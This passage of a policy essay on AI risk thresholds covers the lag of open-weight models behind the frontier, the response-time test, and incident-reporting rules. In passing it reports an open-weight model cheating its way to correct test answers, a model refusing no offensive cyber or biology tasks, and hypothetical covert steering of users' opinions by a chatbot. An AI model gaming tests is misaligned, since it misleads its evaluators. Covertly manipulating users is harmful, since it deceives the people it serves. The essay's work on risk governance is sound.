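Toner would use the buffer to prepare for when the capability is widely available. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies improve their cybersecurity. The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee the capability, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasts therefore lengthen the buffer, as do delays in releasing open-weight models. If a forecast comes three months before the first model with the capability, and an open-weight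 equivalent comes four months after that model, society has seven months to prepare.

Toner accepts that this may not be enough, especially if several new threats arrive together. Somebody could also discover a technique that makes existing open models much better at hacking. In that case there might be no buffer, because people would already have the models.

### The measured gap

Raschka (2026) published the latest measurements in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December 2026. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps) first reached the same score on a general index to when the open-weight model's weights became public. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. The current leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.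 By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

Other researchers have used different tests. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares how long a task each kind of model can complete, and Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) averages the lag over 18 benchmarks. Three sources give figures for cyber skills: AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

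| Measurement | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index, at release | Several major models, 2024–2026 | 2–6 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | Leading models | About 4.4 months |
| Dborin, average of 18 benchmarks | Leading models | Just under 5 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
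| Barry, cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The cyber gap has narrowed from the 6–10 months that AISI measured in 2025, but the general trend is less clear. In June 2026, Dborin found that a straight line through one popular index would bring the gap to zero on 3 December, although the average gap across 18 benchmarks had hardly changed. On that date, Raschka still measured a gap of about three months.

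Capabilities also become cheaper to use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The price falls 75-fold a year when a score is first reached, and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

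*The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in price lower, at 5- to 10-fold a year. Even at the fivefold rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $200 in a year. Capable models can also soon run on home computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip a year or less behind the frontier.

### From a restricted model to a $1,000 attack

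The ability to build a complete exploit for a software flaw went from a restricted model to cheap public access in about six months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that can build sophisticated exploits on its own, and limits access to trusted defenders |
| August | The Chinese company Z.ai releases GLM-5.3, an open-weight model |
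| 29 September | Anthropic reports that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building exploits |
| 30 October | Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 can attack recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing |

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experiment also found the model dangerous. In that experiment, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 studied repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It worked out the flaws and built an attack that could read any file on a computer once its user opened a web page.

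In the months before GLM-5.3, defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). How much this helped depends on how many repairs reached users in time.

### Why benchmark scores can misstate the gap

A model can be further behind the frontier in a dangerous ability than in general test scores, or closer to it. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index, but AISI and CAISI found it far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. One possible reason is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's output, which might pass on common skills better than rare ones. CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier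 on cyber than overall.

The scores can be misleading. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers by cheating in tests by the security company Irregular. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of benchmarks for models of every age, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. An old test that every new model passes would show no gap between them, however different they were.

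Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true gap would then be longer, but society could use the extra months only if the companies told someone what their models could do.

How long a capability stays scarce depends on models' safeguards as well as their abilities. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. People whom the best hosted models would refuse may therefore gain much more from an open-weight release than its capability scores suggest.

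None of these measurements covers manipulation, so a developer that assumed a four-month buffer for it would be relying on figures for other skills. The persuasion experiments give some reason to expect a short gap, since a small open-weight model could match a version of GPT-4o.

### Election defences that fit into the gap

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* groups society's responses to harmful uses of AI by the stage at which they act. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less worthwhile for the user, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. In the paper's election example, someone uses AI to produce false recordings and messages. The initial harm is that voters believe them, and the later impact is that the election result no longer reflects what voters want.

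The measures in this table come from the paper. The last column is a rough judgement of whether each measure could be ready within two to seven months. It is based partly on the cases and experiments in earlier sections.

| Type | Measure | Ready in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make election interference a crime | Only if a law is nearly finished; the EU's duty to disclose chatbots took effect two years after the AI Act became law |
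| Avoidance | Require proof that social media users are human | Possibly, since a platform can decide this alone |
| Defence | Public awareness campaigns | Yes, but the protection may fade within weeks |
| Defence | Provenance labels | Unlikely, because cameras, editing programs and platforms must all support them |
| Defence | Community notes and detection tools | Yes, where a platform already has them |
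| Remedy | Investigate and rerun the election | Yes, if a court already has the power; Romania voted again within six months |

Most measures that can be put in place while a capability is still scarce rely on existing institutions. Governments would have to start on new laws and technical standards before the capability appeared. Remedies can be finished later, because they aren't needed until the harm occurs.

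The time available to put a measure in place is also shorter than the gap. The paper describes adaptation as a cycle of assessing the risk, choosing a response, and carrying it out and checking whether it works. If the gap is four months, and assessing the risk and choosing a response take three months, one month is left to carry out the response and check it. The paper therefore recommends staged release, in which a developer gradually makes a model available to more people.

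Some defences remain difficult no matter how much time society has to prepare. Pilz and colleagues point out that protecting people from AI manipulation may require monitoring their private messages, which many people would consider worse than the risk.

### Slow users and fast attackers

A capability can be widely available before it is widely used. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. If they are right about the pace of effects, society could have years to prepare for some harms, even when open-weight models are only months behind the frontier.

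Their argument is persuasive for harms that depend on organisations changing how they work. Before a hospital can rely on AI for diagnosis, it has to buy a system, test it, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. Any harm from overreliance would therefore build up well after the model became available, and regulators could watch the first hospitals to adopt it.

Attackers have far fewer obstacles. A criminal group needs no regulator's approval and loses little if an attempt fails. A few early adopters can also do a lot of damage. Suppose 1% of attackers and 1% of defenders adopt a new AI tool in its first month. Ten out of 1,000 criminal groups are now more dangerous, while 990 out of 1,000 hospitals still lack the new defence. The defenders are ordinary organisations, so slow organisational change makes this problem worse.

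Even attackers take time to use new capabilities. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. By the end of that month, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. A flaw can be disclosed without being exploited, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Still, the delay between release and misuse seems closer to months than years.

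The operator of a manipulation campaign can start using a new model on the day of its release, but the campaign grows slowly because the operator still has to find an audience. A company that develops its own model and already has an audience doesn't have to build one or wait for an open-weight release.

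## Five ways to use speed in a threshold, tried on the same four cases

A threshold can take the speed of a harm into account in at least five ways, and for manipulation they lead to different decisions.

### The five rules

The simplest way is a severity-only rule, which ignores speed. Two harms with the same severity and likelihood then need the same safeguards, even if one takes an hour and the other a decade. A speed gate, like the fifth criterion in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, excludes a risk unless its harm is immediate or beyond remedy. Under a slow-harm discount, the developer tracks slow harms but protects against them less. Google's remark about "lower velocity" would be an example if it led to a lower security level. Under a checklist, a company considers speed alongside other factors, as it does when identifying its risks under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose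 AI Models*.

The fifth way is a response-time test. The developer decides in advance how much harm would be unacceptable, estimates the time T until the harm reaches that amount, and compares T with the response lag L. If L is reliably shorter than T, the developer can rely on monitoring after release. Otherwise, it has to prevent the harm beforehand. For a harm that starts at H₀ and doubles every D:

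T = D × log₂(unacceptable harm / H₀)

US nuclear regulators make a similar comparison when they define an early release by whether people have had time to evacuate. OpenAI comes close to this comparison in one of the claims it may make for its safeguards, which is that monitors can catch malicious users before they cause "an unacceptable scale of harm", and do so "within an acceptable time frame". It gives no figure for either phrase.

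### Results for the four cases

In the first case, someone uses a model to start an outbreak of a contagious disease. In the second, criminals use one to exploit software flaws in many organisations at once. In the third, a campaign tries to change an election result in the last days before the vote. In the fourth, a company secretly steers its users' opinions through everyday chatbot conversations for several years.

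The comparison assumes that all four cases could do enough damage to concern a safety framework. This is doubtful for the two manipulation cases, but if they couldn't do that much damage, a developer could leave them out under any of the rules. In the table, "strict" means the developer needs tested refusals, controlled access and strong security before release, and "lighter" means it can rely mainly on monitoring after release.

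| Rule | Outbreak | Software flaws | Days before an election | Years of chatbot influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | Strict | Strict | Strict | Strict |
| Speed gate | Strict | Strict | Strict if the harm begins with the result; perhaps untracked if it begins with the campaign | Untracked, unless nobody could reverse it |
| Slow-harm discount | Strict | Strict | Lighter if the developer classes all manipulation as slow | Lighter |
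| Checklist | Strict | Strict | Probably strict | Depends on the weights |
| Response-time test | Strict | Strict for about the first six months | Strict | Lighter for a hosted model with frequent outside checks |

The choice of rule makes little difference to the first two cases, at least when a model is new. It matters mainly for manipulation.

For the outbreak, suppose 1% of infected people die and the developer considers 1,000 deaths unacceptable. The harm reaches that level at 100,000 infections. If cases double every four days, as Covid-19 cases did in Britain, T is about 66 days from a single infection, but only 27 days if an attacker infects 1,000 people at once. A health system that meets the 7-1-7 target takes 15 days, so it seems to pass.

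But countries missed the target in at least half of recent events, and detection alone took up to 157 days, so a developer can't show that L is reliably below 27 days. The answer would change if detection became dependable, but it isn't dependable even in countries with strict laws, such as Thailand.

For software flaws, T is the head start that defenders have before attackers get a similar model. Suppose it is unacceptable for more than 10% of machines to be exposed at that point. Software companies need about a month to write the patches, and on the hopeful patching curve it then takes 143 days of installation for exposure to fall to 10%. Defenders therefore need a head start of about 5.7 months. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, so the test fails if the gap is four months and passes if it is seven. On the gloomy curve, 74% of machines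 never get the patch, so no head start is long enough.

A developer would therefore start with strict safeguards and relax them only if scans showed that the patches had spread. This case became real in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to do so.

In the election case, T is the number of days left before the vote. OpenAI took four days to notice and withdraw its flattering update. With the same lag, it could stop a campaign that began ten days before the vote but not one that began two days before. The operators choose when to start, so the developer has to plan for the later start. A shorter lag would still help by limiting how many people the campaign could reach. In the example election with 5 million voters, the campaign would have to reach 175,000 people on the last day,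 even under the estimate most favourable to it.

Under the speed gate, whether the framework covers the same campaign could depend on when the developer starts counting. A developer that counted from the start of the campaign, and accepted a new election like Romania's as a feasible remedy, could leave it out. The discount assigns one speed to the whole category of manipulation, so a campaign with two days left would get lighter safeguards because other campaigns take years.

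The EU's checklist describes a high-velocity risk as one that can materialise rapidly, "potentially outpacing mitigations", so it already loosely compares the speed of the harm with the speed of the response. But the list has no weights, and companies use it only to identify risks, not to decide whether they are acceptable. The checklist would make no difference in these four cases, because signatories have to assess these risks anyway.

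### When the answer changes for slow influence

The fourth case depends most on figures that nobody has. In the eight-week experiment with a covert chatbot, opinions on universal basic income moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Suppose a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would be unacceptable. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would turn an even split into roughly 58% to 42%.

| Share of the shift that survives each further eight weeks | Time to reach 0.2 |
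|---|---|
| 100% | 47 weeks |
| 90% | 67 weeks |
| Below 83% | Never |
| 30% | Never; it levels off at about 0.05 |

The persuasion experiments suggest a figure near the bottom of this table, since only about 40% of the effect of one conversation remained after a month. But those participants had stopped talking to the persuader. Nobody has measured how quickly the effect fades among people who use the same chatbot every day, or whether a newer model would change their views more in eight weeks.

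The response lag is just as uncertain, because a company that steers its users on purpose won't report itself. In the worst row of the table, an outsider who measured users' opinions every six months would find a shift of 0.11 and have 21 weeks left to get it stopped. With yearly checks, the first result would come five weeks too late. A response that needed a new law would almost certainly miss the deadline. Lighter safeguards are therefore acceptable in this case only if somebody independent measures the effect and already has the power to intervene. They are not acceptable for open weights, which nobody can withdraw.

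The calculation applies to deliberate steering. The same checks could detect a chatbot changing people's views without anyone intending it, but the Code of Practice might not cover that case because it defines harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs.

### Using speed to choose the kind of safeguard

Speed can also help a developer choose between kinds of safeguard without weakening any of them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a mostly Chinese group of experts, sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how often the harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Consequences depend on how many people the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.

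The group recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release when a harm is urgent, widespread and hard to reverse. When the effects build up gradually and there is more time to intervene, it recommends long-term monitoring and early adjustment. For urgent but local harms, such as individual frauds, it recommends a rapid response. The outbreak clearly needs prevention, and chatbot influence clearly needs monitoring. But the group sets no numerical limits for either dimension, so two developers could classify the election case differently.

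Monitoring is a weak safeguard if the developer decides what to do only after seeing the results. A preset trigger avoids this. For example, a company could agree that if any monitored opinion moved by 0.1 standard deviations more among its users than in a comparison group, it would restore an earlier version of the model within a week and notify the regulator. Measuring this is practical, since a survey of about 1,600 people in each of two randomly chosen groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size. Choosing which opinions to monitor is harder. A company that knew the list could influence its users' opinions on other topics, so the outside evaluator should keep part of the list secret.

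Reliance on chatbots needs a different trigger, because the damage may not show while people still have the tool. The World Internet Conference cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those given an AI tutor that could provide answers directly did better in practice, but after the researchers took it away, they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI. A developer or a school could run short trials like this each year instead of waiting for a generation of students to leave school.

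Google could set such triggers as Tracked Capability Levels, which its newest framework adds below the critical levels to cover significant rather than severe risks. It has set one for CBRN threats and one for models that might evade oversight, but none for manipulation. A tracked level for manipulation would commit Google to assessing and reducing the risk while the harm was still small.

### Incident-reporting deadlines

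Regulators already set time limits for reporting AI incidents, though not for releasing models. Under the Code of Practice, except in unusual circumstances, a company must send the European AI Office a first report within a set number of days after it knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in an incident.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
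| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

These deadlines don't depend on severity alone, since a company has less time to report a stolen model that hasn't hurt anyone yet than to report a death. A likely reason is that a quick warning can still limit the damage from a theft. If so, the drafters were already considering the value of a fast response.

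California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Californian rule is faster in an emergency, but its definition of an incident covers such things as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would not include an ordinary manipulation campaign.

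Neither set of deadlines fits all four cases. If cases double every four days, an outbreak grows almost sixfold in the ten days that the European rule allows after a death. An election campaign would probably fall under fundamental rights, with 15 days to report. A company that discovered the campaign two days before the vote could meet that deadline by reporting it 13 days after the vote. Romania's court annulled the election within 12 days of the first round.

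For slow influence, the main problem is that the clock starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident, and a deadline doesn't require the company to look for one. The European rules partly address this by requiring monitoring after release. They also state that companies need to keep track of relevant information before they learn of an incident, because evidence may otherwise be lost or overwritten. Companies must keep incident documentation for at least five years. That is probably long enough for a campaign that lasts two or three years, but too short for a harm that takes a generation to appear.

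The reports could also supply some of the missing figures for L. Each must give the best available start and end dates of the incident. If regulators also recorded when the company became aware of it, they could calculate how long detection took, much as health officials do for outbreaks. But many governments aren't ready to collect such data. In the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

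### Whether anyone can estimate the times

T and L are hard to estimate, so a rule that depends on both could give false confidence. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that risk estimates for rare or new catastrophes may give a very broad plausible range instead of a clear line. They still favour "good, not perfect" thresholds, with a margin of safety for the uncertainty.

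A response-time test needs less precision than this objection suggests, because the developer only has to know which of two times is longer. In the outbreak case, detection takes 157 days and T is 27 days, so no plausible correction would reverse their order. Precision matters when the two times are close, as they are for software patches and chatbot influence. A developer could then require L to be at most half of T. For chatbot influence, T is 47 weeks, so checks every six months would no longer be enough. Checks every three months would leave about ten weeks to respond.

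If nobody can estimate one of the times at all, the developer needs to assume by default either that society will respond in time or that it won't. The second assumption is safer and gives the developer a reason to fund the missing research, but it would impose strict safeguards on some harmless models. That drawback is easier to accept for open weights than for a hosted model whose safeguards the developer can adjust every week.

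### The reward for calling a harm slow

Developers have a commercial interest in classifying a harm as slow, and their own employees usually choose the classification. Under the speed gate, classifying a harm as slow can remove a whole category of tests and safeguards, and under the discount it makes them cheaper.

There is some evidence that outsiders can't easily check such decisions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies for the nonprofit SaferAI. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025 and dropped persuasion, some safety experts praised the clearer risk categories, while others, including former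 OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns (Fortune, 2025).

The response-time test leaves this incentive in place, because a developer would gain by claiming a quick response. But outsiders can check that claim more easily than a claim that a harm is slow. An evaluator could run a harmless practice campaign on the company's service, without telling the monitoring team, and record how long the accounts stay open. This drill would measure only the company's part of the response, so electoral authorities and courts would have to take part in some drills for evaluators to measure how quickly they act.

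The results also have to come out in time. The Code of Practice requires companies to give independent evaluators access to their models, but normally lets companies delay publication of the findings by up to 30 business days. A six-week delay does little harm if the findings concern gradual influence, but it could hide a serious weakness until after an election.

### Vague terms and criteria for acceptable risk

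Existing thresholds are already vague, and extra factors could make them vaguer. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies, and all scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores reflect written commitments, not what companies do, and Google and OpenAI have since published newer documents. But OpenAI's "acceptable time frame" is the kind of phrase the study criticises.

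This is a good argument against the checklist and the discount. If a company hasn't defined "severe", adding "fast" only gives it more discretion. The response-time test at least requires the company to state how much harm is unacceptable, because otherwise it can't calculate T. The drawback is that people have three numbers to argue about.

Response time could fit into published proposals for acceptance criteria. Stelling and colleagues build on a framework by Campos and others, in which a company first states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, then sets paired thresholds for an indicator of risk and an indicator of control. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to reach the matching one, or the company pauses. Response lag would work as an indicator of control. For instance, a company might commit that once a model moves opinions by 10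 points in a test conversation, the monitoring team must find and close at least 19 out of 20 practice campaigns within two days.

The order of these steps matters because a company that measured its own response time first could choose a level of unacceptable harm that it could already meet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows established standards in placing the choice of criteria at the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk.

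European rules allow such a criterion. For each of the four specified risks, signatories of the Code of Practice must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and they may add other suitable metrics. They also need a safety margin for later improvements in the model and for safeguards that fail. Only risks outside the four can have criteria without tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* seems to fall short of these rules because it sets out no tier for manipulation, one of the four.

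The law can also discourage developers from making precise commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to respond within two days is easier to fine than one that promises to respond promptly. Regulators would probably have to require every developer to state a response time, so that companies don't increase their risk of a fine by being specific.

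### Keeping slow harms on the agenda

Strict rules for fast harms could leave too few people and too little money to address slow ones. Raman and colleagues argue that company frameworks already concentrate on the misuse of advanced capabilities and leave out long-term effects such as large-scale discrimination and declining democratic norms. They expect the most likely insidious risks to come from the combined effect of many AI systems in important areas of life, which no test of a single model would reveal.

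It is also reasonable to worry that if a framework tried to cover every gradual social change, its staff might have less time to prevent an epidemic. Severity thresholds exist partly to avoid that. But the two kinds of work compete less than they seem to, because they need different resources. Preventing an AI-assisted outbreak takes biologists, security engineers and a great deal of computing power, while the checks on chatbot influence described above would take survey researchers and a few thousand volunteers.

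The main difficulty with slow harms is getting managers' attention, since an incident rarely forces a decision. Fixed review dates could make up for this. Companies that follow the European rules already have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If each update had to include the latest measurements of users' opinions and reliance, somebody would have to look at them twice a year even if nothing had gone wrong.
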